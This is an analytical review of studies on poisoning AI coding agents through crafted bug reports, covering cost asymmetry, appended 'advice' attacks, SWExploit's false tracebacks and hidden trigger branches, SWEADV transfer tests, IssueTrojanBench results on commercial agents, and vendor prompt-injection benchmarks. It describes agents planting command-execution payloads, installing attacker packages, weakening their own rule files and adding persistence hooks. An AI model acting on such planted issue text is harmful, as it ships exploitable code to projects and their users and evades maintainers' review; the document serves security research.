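Przymus and colleagues argue that the attacker has a large cost advantage, since writing a report is far cheaper than processing it. Their average costs scale up as follows:

| Step | Who pays | Cost per report | Cost of 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report | Attacker | About $0.0003 | $0.30 |
| Filter it with a language model | Project | About $0.003 | $3 |
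| Run the repair agent | Project | About $0.87 | $870 |

If every report reaches the agent, the project spends about 2,900 times as much as the attacker. A good filter would narrow the gap, but the best filter in the study caught only two of the eight deceptive-noise reports.

The repair cost varies widely by model. In Mehta's tests, which used real bugs and a simpler harness, the average cost per run ranged from $0.34 for Llama 4 Maverick to $3.56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, 1,000 reports would cost the project $340 to $3,560. A limit of $2 per report, like the one the researchers used, would cap the bill at $2,000. A daily limit could cap it much lower, but the agent would have less capacity for honest reports.

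The lost reviewer time is probably a bigger problem than the $870, especially for a volunteer project. If each report leads to a pull request and a maintainer spends ten minutes reviewing it, 1,000 reports take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

The ratio overstates the attack's power, though. Przymus and colleagues point out that a small number of well-written reports can slip under rate limits, but ten reports cost the project under $9 in computing and take up less than two hours of review. To do serious harm through waste alone, the attacker has to send hundreds of reports to the same project, and somebody would notice. The attacker would also need enough accounts to post them, and the $0.30 doesn't include the cost of those accounts.

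Still, a rise in volume need not look like an attack. curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended its reward programme for security reports on 1 February 2026 because of junk submissions. By April the junk had largely stopped, according to the project's account in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Only 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability. curl does not attribute this to sabotage, and some of the remaining reports may describe ordinary bugs. But a project with that many plausible reports already has to investigate most of them without finding a vulnerability, and a few dozen malicious ones would be hard to pick out.

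Invented bug reports take few resources to produce, which especially helps an attacker who wants to plant a vulnerability. The attacker needs only one harmful patch to pass review, and can send reports to hundreds of projects so that each maintainer sees a single, ordinary-looking one.

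## How can a patch pass every test and still contain a planted weakness?

A patch for an invented bug can fail the project's tests, as half of the reversed security fixes did. An attacker can avoid this by starting from a real bug. The agent fixes the bug and the tests pass, but the patch also contains a weakness in behaviour that no test checks.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the date-handling library has one test for an empty string and forty for dates in various formats. Passing them all shows that the library gives the right answer for those 41 inputs, but not how it handles other inputs or what else the code does while it runs. The patched function could write every string it receives to a log, or run a system command whenever the string starts with a particular word, and all 41 tests would still pass.

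Most tests check that a wanted feature works. Developers could also test for a planted weakness, but they would first have to guess what it might be, which is hard before a security incident has shown them what to look for.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) give an example that involves no attacker. They asked an agent to secure a program that built a system command from outside text. The agent added a length check, renamed some variables and left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless input, so they passed. A malicious command short enough to get through the length check would still run.

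The tests in SWE-bench leave another gap because they come from the developers' own fix. Some fail before that fix and pass afterwards, and the rest check that nothing else broke. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (Chen and Jiang, 2024) compared the patches of ten agents with the developers' fixes for 500 issues. (Chen and Jiang are a separate team from Chen and colleagues, who devised the ten-round attack.) Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the patches that passed every test changed exactly the same functions as the developers' fix. Tests built around one fix may barely exercise the functions that a different fix changes.

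### Weak patches without an attacker

Agents sometimes add weaknesses that nobody requested, and estimates of how often they do so differ widely. Before testing its attack, *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* ran mini-SWE-agent on unmodified SWE-bench issues and screened the patches that passed every test for potential security problems. It flagged 6.0% of these patches when the agent used Qwen3-Coder, 5.0% with Kimi-K2-Instruct, 4.5% with GPT-5 mini and 4.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.

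Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, found far fewer weaknesses. They took published patches from four agents for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set and ran three static analysis programs on each changed file, before and after the patch. They kept a file only if at least two of the programs raised new warnings in it, and one researcher then judged each warning by hand. For SWE-agent, this filter cut 1,057 warnings to 54, and the researcher confirmed four weaknesses.

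Chen and Jiang found none at all. They used SonarQube, another static analysis program, on the patches that had resolved their issues.

| Study | Patches examined | How the researchers looked | Patches with a new weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Passed every test; one agent, four models | Screening for potential problems | 4.3–6.0% |
| Sajadi and colleagues | All patches, working or not; four agents, 2,294 issues | Two of three programs, then a manual check | OpenHands 11 (0.5%), SWE-agent 4 (0.2%), AutoCodeRover 3 (0.1%), HoneyComb 2 (0.1%) |
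| Sajadi and colleagues | The developers' own fixes for the same issues | Same | 2 (0.1%) |
| Chen and Jiang | About 1,640 patches that passed every test; ten agents | SonarQube | 0 |

The choice of denominator explains only a little of this difference. OpenHands resolved about 674 of the 2,294 issues. Even if all 11 of its weak patches were among those 674, the rate would be 1.6%, still well below 4.3%.

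The filtering matters more. Sajadi and colleagues left out test files, scripts for reproducing a bug and other leftovers, because these would not become part of the product. Of the 195 OpenHands warnings that passed the two-program rule, 122 were in such files. The two-program rule also discards some real weaknesses. The researchers reviewed 60 warnings that only one program had raised and found that six pointed to new insecure code, four of them in developers' patches. They caution that the sample is too small to give an error rate. But the rule removed about 1,000 warnings for SWE-agent alone, and if just 1% of those were real, they would outnumber the four confirmed weaknesses. The manual check raises the count, because the researcher who did it assumed that an attacker's input could reach any flagged function.

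SonarQube probably found no vulnerabilities in the 1,640 patches because its rules did not cover the kinds of weakness that the other teams counted. At a rate of 4.3%, about 70 of the patches would be weak, so luck cannot explain finding none. SonarQube also reported no vulnerabilities in the project files before any patch, or in the developers' fixes. Chen and Jiang instead attribute the result to good performance by the agents, which is less likely.

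Honest issues appear to lead to confirmed weaknesses in well under 2% of patches, while a looser screen flags around 5%. Except for OpenHands, the agents have confirmed counts close to the developers'. Much of the OpenHands count comes from a few runs that went badly wrong. Three issues account for 35 of its 44 confirmed weaknesses, and its patch for one of them was more than 500,000 lines long.

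One of the OpenHands patches shows how an agent can add a weakness while fixing a bug. A Django user reported that form validation failed because a sorting keyword ended up in the wrong part of a database query. Django's developers fixed this by removing the sorting instruction before building the query, whereas OpenHands bypassed Django's query builder and assembled the query as text. Its patch handled values safely but inserted column names directly, so a malicious column name could alter the query. Someone writing a test for the sorting bug would have no reason to try a malicious column name.

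Patches that pass their checks contain weaknesses more often when the task concerns security. Bai and colleagues ran seven agent systems on such tasks, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of 1,030 runs (16.5%), the code passed its checks but had a confirmed weakness. In most of these, the agent left out a protection or wrote an inadequate one. It introduced a new weakness in only 52 runs, about 5% of the total.

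### Advice at the end of a real issue

*When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, first posted in October 2025, turns this occasional carelessness into an attack. Peng and colleagues take a real SWE-bench issue, leave its text unchanged and append a few lines of advice. Each version of the advice promotes one type of weakness, using an innocent-sounding reason, such as easier debugging or more flexibility, and several concrete coding suggestions. The description of the bug is still accurate, so the agent can fix the bug and pass the tests.

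For the date library, the advice might recommend logging variable values for troubleshooting. An agent that follows it would write a patch that returns an empty list for an empty string, as the user asked, but also logs every input.

The researchers tested three agents (mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands), each with the four models from the honest baseline, which makes 12 pairs. They tried four weaknesses from the CWE catalogue:

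- CWE-538, writing sensitive information where others may read it, here in a log
- CWE-79, cross-site scripting, where a website passes an attacker's script to other visitors
- CWE-89, SQL injection, where outside text changes a database query
- CWE-94, code injection, where the program runs outside text as code

The logging attack worked far better than the others. The rate of vulnerable patches reached 66.0% for SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, 61.5% for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, and 40.7% for OpenHands with GPT-5 mini. For Kimi-K2-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.8% on untouched issues to 54.2% under attack, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the vulnerable patches. Qwen3-Coder's rate only doubled from 9.5%.

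Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how ordinary each request looks. Programmers routinely add logging, as do agents when they debug. Running text from outside sources as code is a well-known danger, and models learn in training to avoid it. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it, for example by giving the same weakness a more or less ordinary justification.

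Logging is also the mildest of the four payloads. A planted line that logs a date string reveals little, though one in a login function could record passwords. The attacker also needs a way to read the log. A 60% success rate is therefore less alarming for logging than it would be for code injection.

### Why the averages look too low

Some of the published figures seem to contradict each other. Peng and colleagues report overall success rates of 18.1% to 62.9% for the 12 pairs, but their average rates for SWE-agent (14.7%), mini-SWE-agent (10.4%) and OpenHands (9.7%) are all below that range.

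The figures are consistent if the averages also cover the four weakness types. The three agents' averages have a mean of 11.6%, so the mean rates for the four types must add up to about 46 percentage points. If the logging attack contributes about 40 of those points, the other three types together contribute only about 6. This agrees with the logging results above and with Chen and colleagues' remark that the attack method's success is close to zero in some settings, such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

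The averages are therefore low because they combine one attack that worked in about half of attempts with three that rarely worked. The exact peak rates are less certain, because Peng and colleagues give both 50.0% and 62.9% as the success rate for SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini.

The baseline rates on untouched issues have a similar problem. Qwen3-Coder's 9.5% baseline counts only logging weaknesses, yet it is higher than the model's 6.0% baseline for weaknesses of every type. The two measurements must differ in the agent, the issues or the method of checking. Such a difference could matter for the rise from 9.5% to 19.0%, though the rise from 0.8% to 54.2% is too large to be affected much.

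### Does the advice contaminate the model's internal state?

An agent takes many steps between reading an issue and finishing a patch. Misleading advice in the issue could work by sending the agent to the wrong files or distorting its reasoning. To test this, Peng and colleagues recorded the steps of a clean run, in which the issue contained no bad advice. They then gave the agent the adversarial issue but forced every intermediate output to match the recording, so only the final patch was the model's own response to the attack.

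With Kimi-K2-Instruct and the logging payload, the attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% when the agent chose its own steps. The advice can therefore work without changing how the agent investigates the bug.

Peng and colleagues attribute the result to "KV cache contamination". When a model processes text, it computes intermediate values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The key-value (KV) cache stores these values so that the model doesn't recompute them at every step. They say the malicious advice enters this cache at the start and biases everything the model writes afterwards.

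The experiment doesn't support such a specific claim. The advice was still part of the model's input when it wrote the patch. The model reads earlier text through the cache, and recomputing everything from the start would give the same result, apart from rounding. The simpler explanation is that the model read the issue and followed the advice in it.

A different experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could block the model's attention to the advice tokens during the final step while keeping the stored values for the clean steps. The model computed those values with the advice in its context, so they could carry the advice's influence even though the text of the steps looks clean. If the attack still worked, "contamination" would be a fair description. If it failed, the model must have been using the advice directly.

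Peng and colleagues' result shows that a monitor could check every search and test run without detecting anything wrong. They argue that defences which only monitor an agent's observable behaviour are therefore fundamentally insufficient. That conclusion also needs narrowing, because the patch that contains the weakness is itself observable.

### Hiding the weakness behind a condition

Following advice about logging changes what the program does on every input. A more dangerous payload, such as running system commands, might break a test if it ran every time. In SWExploit, a ten-round attack, Chen and colleagues avoid this by having the agent place the payload behind a condition that ordinary input doesn't meet. They call this a ghost branch.

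In the date library, the patched function would check whether its input starts with a particular word. If so, the function would pass the input to code that runs system commands. Otherwise, it would behave as before. None of the 41 tests uses that word, so none reaches the payload.

Chen and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. With slightly simplified notation, it is:

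```
choose I′ to maximise   L( run(C + p′, x*), y* )

subject to              p′ = A(C, I′)
                        run(C + p′, x) = y   for every (x, y) in T
```

Here *C* is the project's code and *I′* is a candidate issue. The agent *A* reads both and produces the patch *p′*, and *C + p′* is the patched code. *T* is the project's test suite, a list of inputs *x* with their expected outputs *y*. The attacker wants the patched program to give a harmful result y\* when it receives a trigger input x\*, and *L* measures how close the program comes to doing so.

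The attacker looks for the issue text that makes the patched program misbehave as much as possible on her trigger input x\*, while it still gives the right answer on every input in the test set *T*. Because the tests cover only the inputs in *T*, she can satisfy both conditions as long as x\* is not among them. She doesn't need to see the whole test suite, only to pick a trigger that is unlikely to appear in it.

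### How SWExploit builds the issue

SWExploit first chooses a target function using the traceback search described earlier. The function must take text as input because the trigger is a piece of text. The helper model ranks the candidates mainly by how well their names and purposes match the issue.

The helper model then writes a false traceback in which the program stops because the target function called another function that doesn't exist. It also writes reproduction code that leads to the same error, and adds a requirement of one or two sentences, in the tone of an ordinary development ticket, that describes what the missing function should do. Together, these suggest that part of the bug is the absence of this function, which is the payload, and that a proper fix must add it and call it from the right place.

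SWExploit's false traceback works differently from the advice in Peng and colleagues' attack. An agent can ignore advice and still fix the bug, but if it believes the traceback, it can't consider the bug fixed until it has written the payload. That may be why code injection was one of the more effective payloads for SWExploit, although agents tended to resist it when it was presented as advice. The comparison is loose because the two teams also used different code for that weakness.

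In the template that Chen and colleagues print, the reproduction script also edits the project's source file. It inserts the call to the missing function, along with comments with instructions to leave most of the new lines alone. An agent that runs the script and keeps the edit has already made part of the change the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues don't measure how much of the attack's success depends on this. Such a script is odd in a bug report, and a maintainer who read it would probably ask about it.

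Next, the helper model blends the false evidence into the original issue while keeping most of the description of the real bug. The adversarial issues scored above 0.93 against the originals on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1. This similarity helps explain why agents could still fix the bug. The scores are weaker evidence about whether a person would notice the additions, because a long text with a few new lines would score high anyway.

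In the last stage, refinement, the attacker runs the agent on the issue and uses the result to improve the issue's text. She can't calculate *L* for each version, because she doesn't know which input will trigger the payload until she sees how the agent wrote it. SWExploit instead uses the two simple checks already described, for the payload and for a call to it. If either check fails, the helper model rewrites the issue to state the false requirement more clearly or justify it better. The helper model receives only the payload's location and whether anything calls it, because full patches can be very long.

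Neither check runs the tests. SWExploit relies on the surviving bug description to keep the repair correct. It also doesn't confirm that the payload works, so some patches may count as successes even though nobody can exploit them.

### Results on 300 bugs

Chen and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs, and a payload that runs system commands. They tested 12 pairs of agents and models: mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent with five models each, and ExpeRepair with two. Across the pairs, 69–83% of all patches contained the payload and called it, as did 71–91% of the patches that fixed the bug.

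The percentages are easier to compare as numbers of patches. The counts below are estimates that multiply the published rates by 300.

| Agent and model | Bugs fixed, original issue | Bugs fixed, adversarial issue | Correct patches under attack | Share with the payload | Vulnerable fixes | Correct patches with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 48% | 144 | 78% | 112 | 76 |
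| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 41% | 123 | 80% | 98 | 12 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 11% | 33 | 91% | 30 | 24 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 45% | 135 | 87% | 117 | 61 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 32% | 96 | 82% | 79 | 37 |
| ExpeRepair, Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 48% | 144 | 75% | 108 | 60 |

Mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 fixed about 144 bugs both normally and under attack. About 112 of the fixes made under attack also contained the planted weakness, and a project that accepted every patch with passing tests would have merged them all.

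Chen and colleagues report a peak of 91%, but this is based on only about 33 correct patches. It is compatible with a true rate of about 76% to 97%, a range that includes several of the other pairs. The peak is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash is easier to attack than the rest. That model produced the fewest vulnerable fixes in the table, because it fixed so few bugs.

Chen and colleagues found some rates above 91% when they changed the helper model that writes the issues and kept mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the target. The payload appeared in 94% of correct patches when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the issues, 93% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 39% with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. If this test also used all 300 bugs, the 94% rests on about 123 correct patches, which makes it much more reliable than the 91%. The gap between the models also means that an attacker gains a lot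 from a better writing model, whatever agent the project uses.

Chen and colleagues say that their attack consistently preserves the agent's ability to fix bugs better than earlier methods do. The loss was small for most pairs of agent and model, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 41% to 32% for SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 40% to 30% for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The false evidence apparently distracts some agents from the real bug.

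All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

### Which parts of the attack matter

To see what each stage contributes, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time, using mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Version | Bugs fixed | Payload present and called | Same, among correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 42% | 77% | 80% |
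| Without module 1 | 35% | 1% | 0% |
| Without module 2 | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Without module 3 | 40% | 53% | 63% |

Without module 2, the agent fixed far fewer bugs. We would expect this if module 2 writes the issue, blending the false evidence into the text while keeping the original description intact. The result therefore supports the earlier assumption that the modules are numbered in the order of the stages (choosing the target, writing the issue and refining it).

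Refinement helps, but the attack doesn't depend on it. Without module 3, about 76 of the 300 bugs would still have ended in a correct patch with the payload, compared with about 101 for the complete attack. An attacker may not know which agent to test her draft on, but she could post it unrevised and still succeed about three-quarters as often.

The trigger can be an ordinary string. The main experiment used a meaningless sequence of letters. When Chen and colleagues tried a common word, a date and a well-known web address instead, the share of patches with a working call to the payload rose slightly, from 79% to between 82% and 85%. They argue that developers wouldn't find such strings suspicious, since millions of projects contain them. They are right about the strings, but a reviewer would also have to overlook the next line, which runs a system command.

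### Why the older attacks scored near zero

Chen and colleagues ran Peng and colleagues' attack for comparison, and it produced the weakness in at most 8% of all patches and 20% of correct ones. The much higher rates in the original study could still hold, because the comparison used a payload that runs system commands and required other code to call it, whereas the original attack did best with logging. A log line sits inside the function that the agent is repairing, so it needs no separate call. If the agent instead adds a command-running function as a helpful extra, it may never add code that calls it.

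An adapted version of the attack by Przymus and colleagues also scored below 10%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the same problem: the agents wrote the dangerous function, but the rest of the program didn't use it. The false traceback in SWExploit is meant to solve this problem by naming the place from which the program must call the new code.

### How many of the patches could someone exploit?

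To check whether the payloads worked, the researchers wrote trigger inputs by hand. Each input should make the program create a directory, a harmless stand-in for a real attack. The 13% exploit rate mentioned earlier, for mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was the lowest of the 12 agent-model pairs. For the other 11, the inputs worked in 22–54% of all patches and 31–73% of correct ones.

For mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, the inputs worked against 53% of correct patches. That reduces the estimate from 112 vulnerable fixes to about 76 with a demonstrated exploit. The true number may be higher because an attacker who can read the merged patch could tailor an input to it.

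A working payload is useful to the attacker only if she can get the trigger to it. She can type the trigger into a form if a website passes visitors' text to the date library. But if the library runs only in a script that processes its owner's own files, the payload may stay in the code for years without any outsider being able to reach it.

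## Do the attacks work on other models, and do stronger models resist them?

The ten-round attack used models from 2025 or earlier, and the attacker could revise each issue after seeing how her target responded. On a real issue tracker, she may get only one attempt at an agent she has never tested. Trad and colleagues built SWEADV, a set of 750 adversarial issues, to measure how well the same text works on several models without revision.

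### One text for every model

SWEADV pairs each of 150 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified with five weaknesses:

- Command execution: the program runs a command that the attacker supplies.
- Unsafe deserialisation: the program rebuilds an object from data that can carry the attacker's code.
- Path traversal: the program writes a file to a location the attacker chooses.
- Denial of service: the program uses a text-matching pattern that takes extremely long on certain inputs.
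- Weak hashing: the program protects sensitive values with an outdated algorithm.

Each weakness has a code template in which a helper function reads a value from an environment variable and passes it to the dangerous operation. A script bases the helper's name on the function that needs repair and the surrounding code, so that the helper fits the project's style. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrites the real issue to add a request for the helper, while keeping the description of the bug.

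One of the bugs made astropy, an astronomy library, give wrong results for nested models. The adversarial issue includes a false traceback and a request for a small hook that runs before the faulty function. The agent fixed the bug and wrote the hook, which runs any command stored in an environment variable.

The rehearsals used mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the stand-in agent. The agents under attack also used mini-SWE-agent, so the experiment measures transfer between models but not between harnesses. A text could qualify even if the stand-in's patch failed the tests.

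### Results for three models

Trad and colleagues report three rates, each as a share of all attempts. The fix rate counts patches that pass the tests, and the injection rate counts patches that contain the payload and call it. The ASR counts patches that meet both criteria. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Fix rate, original issue | Fix rate, adversarial issue | Injection rate | ASR | Payload share among correct patches |
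|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% |

Attack text that wasn't adapted to the target therefore worked about half the time. The attack success rate was highest for weak hashing on MiniMax-M2.5 (64.0%) and lowest for path traversal on DeepSeek-R (40.0%). Trad and colleagues suggest that code that writes files is more likely to interfere with the tests than a hashing helper, which is short and self-contained.

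Multiplying the fix rate under attack by the injection rate gives 51.9%, 54.8% and 48.9%, all within a percentage point of the measured ASR. An agent thus seems about as likely to plant the payload whether or not it fixes the bug. In about half of the unsuccessful attempts, the patch contained a working call to the payload but failed the tests.

This affects any comparison between models. Suppose a new model plants the payload in 60% of patches but fixes 95% of bugs. Its ASR would be about 57%, higher than any in the table, even though it plants the payload less often.

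GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs under attack than it did normally. Trad and colleagues think the extra implementation detail in the adversarial issues helped it. The issues also name the function that needs repair, which may explain part of the gain.

### Why did the older attack do so badly in the re-run?

Trad and colleagues also tried SWExploit, the ten-round attack, on the same three models. The payload appeared in 18.8% of patches from GPT-5-Mini, 23.2% from MiniMax-M2.5 and 26.4% from DeepSeek-R. Chen and colleagues had reported 69–83% for the pairs of agents and models they tested.

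The newer models can't be the main reason the re-run of SWExploit gave a different result, because they planted SWEADV's payloads in 75–82% of patches. That is close to the roughly three-quarters originally reported for SWExploit, and the two papers disagree only about the re-run.

Four-fifths of the adversarial issues in the re-run were reconstructions. Chen and colleagues had released their adversarial issues for command execution, but only the resulting patches for the other four weaknesses. Trad and colleagues rebuilt the missing issues by putting instructions for a different helper into the same surrounding text. There is some sign that the reconstructions were crude. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when told what to look for, classified 98.5% of the re-run's issues correctly, compared with 66.0% of SWEADV's.

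The original texts probably did poorly, as the rebuilt ones did, since Trad and colleagues describe the success rates as similar across weaknesses, with a few exceptions. The 18.8% average alone would also fit a 94% success rate for the original texts and zero for the four groups of rebuilt ones.

Those texts were no longer adapted to their target, which had been their main advantage, and this explains part of the drop. When Chen and colleagues removed the refinement stage, the payload rate fell from 77% to 53%, still twice the rate in the re-run. They also state that their attack transfers well between models, but the re-run gives little support for that.

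The re-run also used a different selection of bugs, 100 from SWE-bench Lite for which results existed for all five weaknesses. The models fixed about 95% of them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 46–53% of the full set of 300 in the original study. Trad and colleagues attribute the high fix rate to the difficulty of the benchmark, but more likely their selection favoured bugs that agents can easily solve. Easy bugs should raise the ASR, if anything, because nearly every patch passes the tests. Although nobody has tested this, they might also lower the injection rate, because an agent that sees the real fault at once may have less use for the false evidence.

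The counting method may also have contributed. SWExploit hides its payload behind a trigger word in the program's input, while the check for SWEADV looks for an attacker's value in an environment variable. Unless the researchers adjusted the check, it would have missed some working payloads. Every patch with a payload in the re-run also passed the tests, which is odd because, with fix rates of about 95%, four to seven of those patches per model should have failed. For GPT-5-Mini alone, the chance of seeing no failures is about 1.5%, if whether a patch carries a payload is as unrelated to whether it fixes the issue as it was in SWEADV.

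The rebuilt texts and the lost adaptation are the most likely causes of the gap. Running the original command-execution issues on both the old and the new models, with the same check, would show how much each contributed. Until someone does this, the re-run is poor evidence that SWExploit is a weak attack, or that it is weaker than SWEADV.

### The test on Claude Opus 4.5

Trad and colleagues tested whether a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, would resist the attacks. It was expensive to run, so they gave it only the 206 issues where the attack had worked on all three other models. It fixed the bug in 98.1% of cases, planted the payload in 86.4% and did both in 85.4%, or about 176 issues.

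This 85.4% is not comparable with the 48.5–54.0% in the table, because the researchers chose the 206 issues on which the attack had already worked against all three other models. The attack's success rate against those models on these issues is therefore 100%. It would probably have been lower on a second run too, since an agent's patches vary from run to run, but the researchers did not repeat the test.

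The selection also favoured easy bugs. Given the three injection rates, all three models must have planted the payload for at least 249 issues, so the 206 selected issues must be those where every patch also passed the tests. Three cheaper models had therefore already fixed these bugs, which explains most of Opus 4.5's near-perfect fix rate.

Opus 4.5's results on the other 544 issues are unknown. Its ASR on the full set could be anywhere from 23%, if all of those attacks failed, to 96%, if they all succeeded. The test does show that the model was not immune, and that texts tried out on a Gemini model can work on a Claude model.

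### Are better models easier to mislead?

Trad and colleagues suggest from this result that better coding models "might actually be easier to fool" because they follow instructions so well. This is reasonable, since a weak model may overlook a secondary requirement at the end of a long issue, or break the repair while trying to add it, whereas a strong model does everything the issue asks for, including adding the attacker's helper.

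The best support comes from *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), which tests a different kind of attack. The attacker plants text in a rule file, which holds a project's standing instructions for coding agents. The text leads the agent to use an invented package, such as numpy_hl instead of numpy, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. In the same harness, more capable models were more vulnerable. Texts developed on the small model Qwen3-Coder-30B in the OpenHands harness also worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where success rates ranged from 31% to 59% across five target packages.

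An agent has good reason to obey a rule file, though, because the project's maintainers normally write it. That reason doesn't apply to a stranger's issue, and a more capable model might be better at telling the two apart.

The three main SWEADV results do not fit the idea either. GPT-5-Mini fixed the fewest bugs on the original issues and had the highest injection rate, while MiniMax-M2.5 fixed the most and had the lowest. This is at most weak evidence, since it comes from only three models, each from a different developer.

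There are also reasons to expect stronger models to resist the attacks. Developers can train them to refuse harmful actions and to distrust instructions in outside text. A model that understands code better should also be better at recognising that a date parser doesn't need to run system commands. But a model can only refuse a harmful action if it recognises the harm. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that in cybersecurity, ordinary technical details often hide a harmful purpose. The paper is about people who misuse coding agents themselves, but SWEADV's issues rely on the same effect.

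As models improve, they may therefore get better at carrying out whatever the issue asks, which raises the ASR even if their judgement stays the same. They may also get better at noticing a bad request, which lowers it. Which effect is larger probably depends more on what a developer trains for than on the model's general ability, and tests of commercial agents are consistent with this.

### Malicious requests to commercial agents

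*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested the commercial products Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in six combinations of product and model. The attacks succeeded in 66.5% of runs, meaning that the agent carried out an unsafe action such as installing the attacker's package.

The issues fall into four categories. Vaughan (2026), in a summary also titled *IssueTrojanBench*, gives the results for each:

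| Category | What the issue gets the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain poisoning | Install a package the attacker controls | 96.6% |
| Security policy bypass | Weaken the files that hold the agent's own rules | 84.7% |
| Persistence hook | Place a hidden script where the machine will run it again later | 59.8% |
| Resource exhaustion | Run a script that overloads the machine | 24.9% |

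Agents resisted more often when the action looked less like normal development work. Installing a package is routine when fixing a bug, and the agent may be unable to tell who controls the package. Bug fixes rarely involve starting 10,000 threads. The advice attack showed a similar pattern, as logging succeeded far more often than code injection.

According to Vaughan, the attacks succeeded in 84.8% of runs with GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% with Sonnet 4.6. Together with the overall total, these figures imply a rate of about 63% for GPT-5.4. The newer OpenAI model was therefore more resistant than the older one, contrary to the instruction-following argument.

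Singh and colleagues found that almost all the blocking came from the models rather than the products around them. The actions that Sonnet 4.6 blocked were mostly ones with serious consequences. Claude Code's low attack success rate in Vaughan's comparison of products reflects this model, since his averages imply that the attacks succeeded in about 66% of runs when Claude Code used GPT-5.4.

The study is smaller than its 4,176 runs suggest. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, the 696 issues are variations on six original issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests. The researchers also used only one prompt from the developer. Changing the wording's position, language or capitalisation made no difference, so many of the runs repeat almost the same test. The 66.5% is therefore weak evidence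 about the average malicious issue on GitHub, but a gap of 44 percentage points between models is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

Vaughan reports the same 72.2% success rate for attacks delivered through issue bodies, comments, PDF files, websites and comments in source code, but 16.7% for attacks placed in the hidden description of an image. Those percentages equal 13 and 3 out of 18, so this comparison may rest on very few runs.

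### What Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and taking over a system.

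An attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, and a 0.3% chance in the coding scenarios. The chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Anthropic left out results for models that had been targets in Gray Swan's recent competitions, because many of the attacks were tailored to them.

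These are fixed attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and still fall to new ones. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan recently built a stronger version, with these results for models that reason before they act:

| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with extra safeguard |
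|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The percentages are shares of all attempts. The extra safeguard inspects the results of the agent's tool calls before the model acts on them. Even with this safeguard, the stronger attacker succeeded against every model in the table at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios.

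The attacker has advantages that an outsider on GitHub lacks. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, and its 200 attempts would attract attention on a public issue tracker. These success rates come from a stress test, and an outsider who submits one issue should succeed much less often.

How well a model appears to resist attacks also depends heavily on the attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding test. A few months later, a better-trained attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against the newer Opus 5. The tests differ, but the higher success rate is more likely due to the improved attacker than to a decline in the models.

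Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. That is encouraging, but the filter had presumably removed the requests that looked most dangerous, so Fable 5.1 may have faced easier requests.

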